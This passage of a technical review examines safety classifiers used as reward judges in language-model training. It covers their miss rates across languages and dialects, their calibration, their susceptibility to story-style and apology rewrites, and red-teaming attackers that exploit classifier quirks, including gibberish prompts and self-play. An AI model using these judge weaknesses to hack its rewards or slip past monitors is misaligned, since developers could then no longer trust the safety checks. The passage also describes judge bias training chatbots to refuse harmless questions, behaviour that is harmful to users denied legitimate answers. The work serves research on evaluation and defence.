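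Some of the paper's numbers conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages must be the wrong way round, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports that labels become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. With the percentages corrected, 78% of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless.

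This selection makes the test much harder than ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless response in it, and it contained few of the plain refusals that make up most responses to an attack. Suppose an attack draws 900 plain refusals and 100 responses that StrongREJECT flags. A judge that classifies every refusal correctly but only half of the flagged responses is 95% accurate overall, but 50% accurate on the flagged responses, the only ones labelled. The headline result may be correct for responses that StrongREJECT has flagged, but it doesn't apply to all responses to attacks.

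The classifiers did better in CourtGuard's test of attacks. Three people labelled responses to nine kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR, under the MLCommons policy, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786. WildGuard matched the human labels on 88.5% of responses, gpt-oss-safeguard on 91.9% and Llama Guard 4 on 81.5%. JailJudge's fine-tuned classifier matched them on 88.7%, far better than its near-random ranking in the other study. The two studies also used different chatbots and labelling rules, so the StrongREJECT filter may not explain the whole difference.

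Llama Guard 3 did badly in both tests. Its accuracy in CourtGuard's test was 64.1%, while a program that labeled every response safe would have scored about 60%, since roughly 40% of the responses were harmful. Llama Guard 3's categories come largely from the same MLCommons list as the labels, so a difference in policy probably doesn't explain its low accuracy.

No person saw the responses that the StrongREJECT filter judged harmless, so the study can't show how many harmful responses the judges missed in total. The study corrects attack success rates by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. If a judge counts an attack as successful on 80% of requests but only a quarter of those flags are right, the corrected rate is 20%. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add missed harmful responses, so it can only lower the rate.

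The warning about false alarms still holds, especially for Best-of-N. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts at each request, so nearly every request would count as a success. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The researchers recommend counting a request as a success only after several responses to it have been flagged.

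### How far to trust the probabilities

Calibration matters when the probability serves as the reward, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested it for nine classifiers on twelve datasets. They grouped verdicts by confidence, meaning the probability that the classifier gave to its own verdict, and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration gap is

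gap = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose 80 of 100 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.98 but only 64 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 20 have a confidence of 0.70, and 14 are right. The gap is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.144.

On responses, MD-Judge had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 11.4%, compared with 18.8% for WildGuard and 24.0% for Llama Guard 3. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, more than their accuracy justified. When nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a graded reward works much like a 0/1 reward.

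The same classifier can appear well calibrated on one dataset and badly calibrated on another. Llama Guard 3's calibration gap was 11.1% on WildGuardTest and 32.3% on BeaverTails, while Lee and colleagues measured about 5% on their responses with a similar method. Policy differences may again explain part of this variation. If a classifier is confident that a response is safe under its own rules, but the response is unsafe under the benchmark's rules, the disagreement counts as overconfidence.

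Classifiers can also be underconfident. On prompts disguised by attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and a gap of 34.9%. An F1 that high means that at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the gap. The rest must come from WildGuard being right more often than its probabilities implied. Sending its uncertain verdicts to human reviewers would have wasted much of the reviewers' time.

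Reliability also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested ten chatbots' responses to attacks, and the table shows the results for five of those chatbots, in percent.

| Chatbot | Llama Guard 3, F1 | Llama Guard 3, gap | WildGuard, F1 | WildGuard, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.0 | 27.4 | 80.0 | 17.0 |
| Koala | 77.5 | 36.5 | 81.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen | 82.4 | 17.1 | 91.3 | 9.2 |
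| Zephyr | 87.7 | 23.1 | 94.5 | 21.3 |
| Starling | 91.2 | 27.6 | 92.5 | 18.6 |

The results suggest that classifiers trained on one chatbot's responses generalize poorly to those of others. However, the groups were fairly small. F1 also tends to fall when harmful responses are rare, so the low scores on Llama 2's responses may partly reflect its safety training.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the scores of the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens by a constant before turning them into a probability. In the earlier tiger example, the scores differed by 0.8, which gave a 0.69 probability of harm. Dividing both scores by 2 reduces the difference to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60. This doesn't change the ranking of responses or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. With a constant fitted on XSTest, temperature scaling lowered Llama Guard 3's average gap on responses only from 24.0%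 to 22.0%, and it raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Another method, contextual calibration, corrects for the verdict a classifier gives to blank text. It needs no labelled data and helped most classifiers on prompts, but on responses it raised Llama Guard 3's gap to 30.6%.

### From a fixed test to a reward

A benchmark mixes many prompts, so a classifier can score well by recognizing dangerous requests, even if the responses barely affect its verdicts. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing responses with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. Because the blank responses were identical and harmless, the unsafe prompts alone must have lowered the score.

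Lenin and colleagues found the same pattern in an early version of HaloGuard 2.0. They wrote 332 pairs of responses, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The classifier flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. Yet its average F1 on the six standard benchmarks was 72.8, higher than Llama Guard 3's 70.5.

This weakness is especially damaging in GRPO, because a classifier that relies on the prompt gives every response in a group nearly the same reward. Benchmark scores may not show the problem or whether it has been fixed. When Lenin and colleagues trained a version on matched pairs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to 88%, but its average F1 rose by only 0.16 points. They think part of the apparent gain came from differences in writing style, because different models had written the safe and unsafe answers. Having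 one model write both answers removes those differences.

A chatbot's responses also change with every training update, unlike those in a benchmark. As the chatbot becomes safer, plainly harmful answers disappear, and more of the responses left to classify are partial or evasive, like those in the coin-flip study. Accuracy can therefore fall even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Training also makes rewarded responses more common, including harmful ones that the judge wrongly passes. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of a benchmark but always passes one kind of harmful response, which makes up 1 in 1,000 items. Those errors lower its score by only a tenth of a percentage point. If training raises that kind of response to 1 in 5 of the chatbot's answers, and the judge is as accurate as before on the rest, its overall accuracy falls to about 76%. To notice the drop, the developer has to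 keep collecting human labels on new responses, including some that the judge confidently passed.

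## Where the errors fall: language, dialect, style and disputed content

The scores in the previous section are averages, mostly over standard English. A developer who trains a chatbot on a classifier's verdicts also needs to know which texts the classifier gets wrong. If the errors fall mostly on one language or group of people, training can make the chatbot treat those people differently.

### Languages

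The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for 40 languages on RTP-LX, a test of how well classifiers recognise toxic prompts. The last column averages the scores for 30 languages that the report does not list separately.

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic | 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
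| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 77.4 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

WildGuard has the best English score in the table but is nearly useless in Arabic. PolyGuard, a classifier trained on seventeen languages, scores only about 6 points lower in Arabic than in English. Llama Guard 3 performs similarly across languages, but poorly in all of them.

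Qwen3Guard's gap between English and Arabic is 4 points in strict mode and 31 in loose mode. The modes differ only in how they count "controversial" verdicts, so the classifier must be labelling many toxic Arabic prompts "controversial" when it would label similar English prompts "unsafe". A shortage of training data doesn't fully explain this, because loose mode performs better in Spanish than in Chinese, even though Spanish makes up only 3% of Qwen3Guard's training samples and Chinese makes up 27%.

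A reward usually depends on the chatbot's responses, and most of these classifiers have a smaller gap between English and Arabic on responses than on prompts. On a multilingual set of responses, WildGuard's score falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while that of Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode falls only from 78.4 to 77.2. Llama Guard 3 is an exception, falling from 69.7 to 62.6, about twice its drop on prompts.

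The non-English training data for these classifiers is largely machine-translated from English safety data and may not resemble what native speakers write. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, therefore tested classifiers on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. Others were harmless but looked like hate, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives the percentage of errors of each kind. For Qwen3Guard, only "unsafe" verdicts count as flags.

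| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Polish | 31.1 | 18.6 | 63.9 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

Both classifiers flag sentences less often in Hindi than in the other languages, whether the sentences are harmless or hateful. Measuring only false alarms would therefore make the classifiers seem to treat Hindi speakers best, even though they also miss more hateful sentences in Hindi.

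The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed less hate than the 0.6-billion-parameter version in English (8.6% against 15.0%) but more in Arabic (63.4% against 49.7%). The larger model's AUROC in Arabic was 0.59, not much better than chance, although native speakers could tell which of the same Arabic sentences were hateful fairly well.

Sabadin and colleagues all own or advise a company that develops a different kind of harm detector, and they used the classifiers for something other than the classifiers' main task of judging conversations with chatbots. The absolute error rates may therefore be too high, but neither fact readily explains why the same classifier does so much worse in Arabic than in Spanish.

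A judge that misses harm in one language does little to train the chatbot to be safer in that language. If eight harmful Arabic responses all pass, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. Safety learned in English may carry over, but developers can't rely on it. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which a widely used chatbot's safeguards failed on under 1% of harmful requests in English and on 79% in low-resource languages.

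### Dialects and group identities

Concern about dialect predates safety classifiers. Sap, Card and colleagues studied toxicity labels on tweets in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from people misreading the dialect.

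Later tests have found uneven treatment in commercial moderation services too. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, along with Perspective, a toxicity scorer also run by Google. OpenAI required customers to run its service on their data before fine-tuning a GPT model, so the service's errors could affect training directly. The study mainly measured demographic parity, which compares how often a service flags comments about different groups. The gaps were largest for sexual orientation, and OpenAI's service, tested in a version now several years old, treated groups least evenly.

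Demographic parity is a crude measure because it ignores whether the comments should have been flagged. If comments about gay people are abusive more often than other comments in a dataset, an accurate classifier will flag them more often. A classifier that flags at random gets a nearly perfect score. Google's language service had the smallest gaps, but it also flagged a larger share of comments than the others.

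*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran three current classifiers on English sentences from the web. For each group, the table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each classifier flagged, counting "controversial" as a flag.

| Classifier | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
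| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The rates are so high because all these sentences had already set off at least one older filter for slurs, sexual words or toxicity. This filtering also means that the sentences mentioning different groups may differ in content. For example, web pages that mention women and contain sexual vocabulary probably include a lot of pornography. Testing pairs of sentences that differ only in the group's name would show how much the name affects the rates.

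In a smaller sample, two linguistics students would have kept 91.3% of the flagged sentences. But Stranisci and colleagues asked them whether to remove each sentence from training data, not whether it broke a classifier's policy, and oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) gives a clear example of a false alarm. A person writes that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Two of the three general language models shown, acting as moderators, flagged the sentence.

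Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested classifiers on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers built it for chatbot requests, not posts. Llama Guard 3 put reclaimed and hateful uses in largely the same categories, mostly hate. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people. Affectionate uses do neither, so Chance and Chang count these flags as errors under Meta's rules. Across the systems they tested, agreement with the community's labels was worst for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers, where kappa was usually below zero.

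Rewriting the policy to allow reclaimed language helped one classifier, Google's ShieldGemma. In Chance and Chang's test, ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for hateful ones, which made real abuse easier to miss.

Preference reward models have a related problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate test conversations into African American English. All 17 reward models they tested agreed with the original preferences less often on the translated conversations, by an average of 4 percentage points. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured an answer that supplied a PIN when the conversation was in African American English.

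Results are mixed on whether reward models penalise African American English itself. All 17 models scored mainstream English responses higher than machine translations of them into African American English. On pairs written by people, six scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward translations may explain part of the first result, although the human-written texts had no prompt, which reward models are normally given.

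Unfamiliar spelling alone probably doesn't explain dialect errors. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters on image generators, comparing the effect of dialect with that of a similar number of typos. Typos barely changed the filters' error rates, but dialect grammar changed them substantially, except for Indian English, which had almost no effect.

### Style

A judge's verdict can also change when a response's wording changes but its content doesn't. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases. The table shows the effect of the story style.

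| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The rise of 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier means it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses, while WildGuard missed five more. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. On these figures, HarmBench's classifier would miss a chatbot's harmful responses three times as often if they were told as stories, so training with it could favour stories over refusals.

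Apologies have a similar effect on LLM graders, probably because safe responses so often contain one. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave eleven general models two copies of a response, one with an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was a tie. In one example, the chatbot says it cannot respond and then writes the requested tweets about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo almost always picked the copy with the apology, and most of the other graders leaned the same way. Command R leaned against apologies, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected.

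The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the two responses came from different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's responses raised its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the responses mattered more, shifting one grader's results by 29 points. A developer who uses a grader to label preference pairs can offset the order effect by averaging over both orders, but this doesn't correct for the effect of apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that graders that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to sway, so high agreement doesn't rule out these biases.

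These changes in style were not meant to fool the judge. When Eiras and colleagues tested judges on text written for that purpose, every judge was vulnerable to some form of it.

### Disputed content

Some verdicts differ because the classifiers have different rules about what is unsafe. Stranisci and colleagues also ran the three classifiers on about 257,000 sentences that the older filters had passed. Intellectual property and privacy made up 69% of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts. Offensive or stereotyped content made up 75% of MD-Judge's, and politically sensitive topics made up 23% of Qwen3Guard's. Across all the sentences, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard 3's kappas with them were only 0.34 and 0.30.

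The gap between classifiers is widest on political content. Alibaba built its own Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts, on which Qwen3Guard-8B has an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode, compared with 19.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8 for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for political falsehoods, while Llama Guard 3 has only narrower ones for defamation and elections, so Llama Guard 3 scores low mostly because Meta chose different rules. A developer who trains on Qwen3Guard's verdicts adopts Alibaba's view of which political claims are false.

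The "controversial" label gives the developer some choice in how strictly to apply the policy. Alibaba tested the label's value by training a 4-billion-parameter classifier with and without it.

| Prompt set | Without the label | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

The ordinary two-label classifier scores between the two modes on all three sets. A developer can choose the better mode for a benchmark by checking how strict the benchmark's labels are, but a new chatbot's responses have no labels unless people supply them.

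Counting "controversial" as unsafe, the strict reading, also raises the number of false alarms. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 40% to 50% of harmless look-alikes in ten languages when only "unsafe" counted, and 78% to 85% when "controversial" counted too. Used as a reward, the strict reading would push a chatbot away from disputed subjects, while the loose one would let it discuss them but pass more of the toxic Arabic prompts described earlier. A developer may want to set political caution separately from protection in languages where the classifier is weaker, but this one setting controls both.

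### From a false alarm to a refusal

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers about cisgender people and 9% of those about transgender people, roughly the ratio that Stranisci and colleagues found for Llama Guard 3. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if the judge flags it. A refusal always passes, but the developer subtracts 0.07 if the request was harmless.

| Harmless question about | Average reward for answering | Reward for refusing | Training favours |
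|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 0.95 | 0.93 | Answering |
| Transgender people | 0.91 | 0.93 | Refusing |

A difference of four percentage points in the judge's errors can thus push the chatbot in opposite directions. The KL penalty would slow the change, and a refusal penalty of 0.2 would prevent it. Alibaba's hybrid reward gives −10 for an unsafe answer and −5 for a refusal. If a helpful answer scores 2, refusing earns more reward on average only when the judge flags more than 58% of harmless answers. PolyGuard exceeded that rate on the harmless look-alikes in ten of the eleven languages Sabadin and colleagues tested.

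The chatbot could also keep answering but avoid whatever makes the judge flag a response, such as the word "transgender", so its refusal rate would look normal.

A filter has a milder effect when error rates are this low, because deleting 9% of the harmless examples about a group leaves 91% to learn from. The loss can be more serious in pretraining, where filters disproportionately remove African American English, according to research summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

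Using several judges may not solve the problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that models trained on judges' rewards inherit the judges' biases, and that combining judges reduces their individual quirks but not the biases they share. Stranisci and colleagues tested three classifiers from organisations on three continents, and all three flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often.

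The most direct experiment on this transfer is older and didn't use reinforcement learning. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic with four methods, all based on the same human toxicity labels. One fine-tuned it on comments labelled nontoxic, and the others steered or selected its output with classifiers or a second language model.

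Xu and colleagues measured the damage from detoxification with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, perplexity on African American English started at about three times that on white-aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as they strengthened the steering. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when continuing tweets in African American English.

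This shows that training or steering with toxicity labels can widen a gap between groups. Xu and colleagues blame biased labels, which is plausible given Sap and colleagues' results, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Part of the damage may have come from training the models with labels on news-site comments and then testing them on tweets.

Finished chatbots sometimes refuse harmless statements about identity. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said that Judaism was their heritage and identity, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. The model refused 2.8% of the prompts in one entirely harmless set. A safety classifier used in training could have caused these refusals, but so could human preference labels or the choice of training prompts.

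A better test would train two copies of a chatbot that differ only in the judge. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses this design with GRPO, comparing an original reward model with an edited one under the same starting model, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. A separate model checks the responses for wordiness, unsupported confidence and flattery. To measure whether a safety classifier passes its bias about a group to the chatbot, a developer could train one copy with the original classifier and another with a version corrected for false alarms about that group, then compare how often the two copies refuse harmless questions about the group.

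## Training attackers and defenders against the same judge

Developers can use a judge to train the model that writes prompts as well as the model that answers them. The prompt-writing model, called the attacker, is used for automated red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. The attacker writes a prompt, a chatbot (the victim) responds, and the attacker's reward is the classifier's probability that the response is harmful. In joint training, the victim is also trained and is called the defender, so the same classifier rewards both models.

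### Why false alarms pay

Training on a classifier's verdicts rewards a chatbot for harmful responses that the classifier misses. It also rewards an attacker for harmless responses that the classifier wrongly flags, because these earn the same reward as real failures. Such false alarms can be easier to produce than real failures, since the attacker doesn't have to overcome the chatbot's safety training.

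Suppose an attack works on one attempt in 50. The classifier gives the harmful response a 0.95 probability of harm and each of the 49 refusals 0.01, so the prompt's average reward is 0.029. If a nonsense prompt always produces a confused reply that scores 0.25, its average reward is nearly nine times as high. Training then favours the nonsense prompt, even though none of the replies to it would count as harmful at the usual threshold of 0.5.

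Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, guarded against this by also rewarding natural language. Their reward for a prompt is

reward = T^(1/β) × L^(1/γ)

where T is the average probability of harm over several responses (a geometric mean), and L is the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the prompt. The constants β and γ set how much each part counts. If γ is too small, the attacker writes fluent prompts that provoke nothing. If β is too small, Lee and colleagues expect it to drift towards unnatural prompts that exploit quirks of the classifier.

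A small β suppresses weak false alarms. With β at 0.1, a score of 0.9 counts about 366,000 times as much as a score of 0.25. But a false alarm that scores 0.9 counts as much as a correct detection with the same score, so the attacker still gains from the classifier's most confident errors.

### Varied attacks and what their success means

An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one prompt that works and repeat it. Lee and colleagues instead used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with a reward of 0.9 should appear three times as often as one with 0.3. They saved the prompts the network found during training that scored well for both harm and fluency, then trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them.

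They trained attackers against Gemma-2b, a small Google chatbot, and then tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on ten other chatbots. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded on Gemma-2b and three of the others.

| Attacker's training | Gemma-2b | Llama-2-7b | Gemma-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for novelty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
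| GFlowNet | 11.6 | 5.2 | 14.7 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2 | 27.4 | 67.8 | 66.6 |

The attacker in the first row wrote almost the same prompt every time, and it failed completely on nine of the ten other chatbots. The bonus for novelty comes from curiosity-driven red-teaming, a method Hong and colleagues published in 2024. Against Gemma-2b, this method produced varied prompts but no successful attacks.

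The classifier was a RoBERTa hate-speech detector for two older victim models and the original Llama Guard for the rest, including Gemma-2b. In each case, the same classifier supplied the reward and counted the successes. Trying an attack on another chatbot therefore tests the attack but not the judge. If the attack succeeds, the chatbots may share a real weakness, or the prompt may trigger Llama Guard regardless of what the chatbot answers.

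The first row of the table rules out the second explanation for that one prompt, since Llama Guard rated nine chatbots' responses to it as safe. The explanation remains possible for the varied attacks. Llama Guard 3 tends to rate even a blank response as unsafe after an unsafe prompt, so an attacker could earn a good reward with alarming prompts even if the chatbot's answers were empty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier limits their method and that real harm depends on the social context.

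### When gibberish wins

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training without a fluency check. Their attacker and victim were both Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 3 supplied the reward. They report that toxicity classifiers give gibberish roughly random scores, for example between 0.2 and 0.3.

A GFlowNet is especially vulnerable to such scores because it is trained to sample prompts in proportion to their rewards. For every fluent attack that scores 0.9, there may be a million nonsense strings that score 0.25, so the attacker would produce nonsense nearly every time. The table shows how many distinct attacks succeeded among 1,024 attempts under four versions of the reward. Kwon and colleagues counted each group of similar prompts once.

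| Reward | Standard GFlowNet | Kwon and colleagues' pairwise version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score multiplied by the prompt's likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Score, but zero if the whole prompt is too unlikely | 65 | 78 |
| Score, but zero if the least likely tokens are too unlikely | 67 | 108 |

When the classifier's score was the only reward, both attackers converged on gibberish and found nothing. Multiplying the score by the likelihood, as Lee and colleagues did, prevented this but kept the attacker close to what the reference model would have written. The version in the last row averages the log-probabilities of the seven or so least likely tokens and gives no reward if the average is too low. This rejects a run of nonsense but can still allow a long prompt or a single rare name.

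The pairwise version also changes how the attacker learns. The standard method has to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts, which is hard when the rewards are noisy. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing two prompts at a time and lowering

loss = [log(p₁ ÷ p₂) − log(R₁ ÷ R₂)]²

where p is the attacker's probability of writing a prompt and R is the prompt's reward. The loss is zero when the two probabilities have the same ratio as the two rewards. If this holds for every pair, the attacker writes all prompts in proportion to their rewards, which is the same goal as before.

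Comparing two noisy scores can double the noise, so the attacker trains only on pairs whose log rewards differ by more than 0.5. This excludes a pair scored 0.9 and 0.6, whose log rewards differ by 0.41, but includes one scored 0.9 and 0.3, where the difference is 1.10. In a direct comparison, this filter raised the number of distinct attacks from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 83% to 92%.

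In the main experiment, the full method averaged 134 distinct attacks and a success rate of 93%. Ordinary reinforcement learning had almost the same success rate with only three distinct attacks. The same prompts also worked on other chatbots, with success rates of about 15% on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 and 51% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. (The published table lists the last figure as 0.51%, but 90 distinct successes out of 1,024 would be impossible at that rate, so it must be a proportion.)

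A fluency limit removes only the false alarms that look like nonsense. A well-written prompt that draws a harmless but alarming answer still earns a reward, and Llama Guard 3 then counts it as a success. Kwon and colleagues say their attacks also generalise to other classifiers, but this is only partly reassuring because several classifiers in the coin-flip study sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

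The attacks were nevertheless useful for defence. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the victim model to answer each method's attacks with a fixed refusal. A victim trained on the standard GFlowNet's attacks still complied with 22.5% of the new method's prompts, while one trained on the new method's attacks complied with 0.03% of the standard GFlowNet's. These figures depend less on the classifier's weaknesses, because plain refusals are easy to judge, but a measure of over-refusal should still accompany them.

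### One model in both roles

Fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of attacks leaves it exposed to attacks the attacker learns later. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the attacker and defender at the same time in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model for both roles, with different instructions for each.

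Each round starts from a harmful or harmless seed prompt. The attacker rewrites it, disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds. Both write out their reasoning first, hidden from the other. WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

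The defender gains h points for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f otherwise. The attacker's score in this part of the game is the negative of the defender's, which makes the game zero-sum. The table shows the totals for h = 2 and f = 1, chosen here for illustration.

| WildGuard's label for the prompt | WildGuard's labels for the response | Defender | Attacker |
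|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless refusal | +3 | −3 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −3 | +3 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | Harmless refusal | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 |

On a harmful prompt, the defender scores higher for refusing than for giving harmless advice, whereas Alibaba's hybrid reward ranks the advice higher. On a harmless prompt, the attacker scores higher when the defender refuses than when it answers normally, which discourages the defender from over-refusing.

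The attacker also gains points if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, and loses points otherwise. This stops the attacker from turning harmful seeds into harmless questions. But if it disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels it harmless, the attacker loses points for the changed label, and the defender loses points if it refuses. If WildGuard also misses the harm in the defender's answer, the defender gets the full +3.

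Self-RedTeam therefore trains the attacker to fool the defender but not WildGuard. A harmful response that WildGuard misses counts as a defeat for the attacker, so training discourages attacks that fool both models, which are probably the most dangerous ones.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. According to the theorem, if the attacker and defender reach such an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible prompt.

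The proof works by contradiction. In the theorem's simplified game, an unsafe response scores −1 for the defender, and a safe response scores 0 or more. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still draws an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average score can't be above −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so its average can't be below 0. These limits contradict each other, so no prompt draws an unsafe response at equilibrium.

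"Safe" in this theorem means that the judge gives a score of at least 0. If a judge passed any harmful instructions told as a story, a defender that answered every harmful request with a detailed story could score higher than one that refused, because refusals score only 0 in the simplified game. No prompt would lower the storytelling defender's score, so it would count as safe under the theorem. WildGuard doesn't pass every such story, but in Eiras and colleagues' test it missed more harmful responses after they were rewritten as stories. Self-RedTeam's actual rewards include a bonus for refusing harmful prompts, which gives some protection as long as WildGuard classifies the prompt as harmful.

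The guarantee is also weaker for a chatbot that varies its responses. The attacker can exploit a prompt only if the defender's average score on it is low. If a prompt the attacker doesn't normally use drew nine responses worth +1 and one worth −1, the average would be 0.8, and the attacker would have no reason to switch to it, even though one response in ten would be unsafe.

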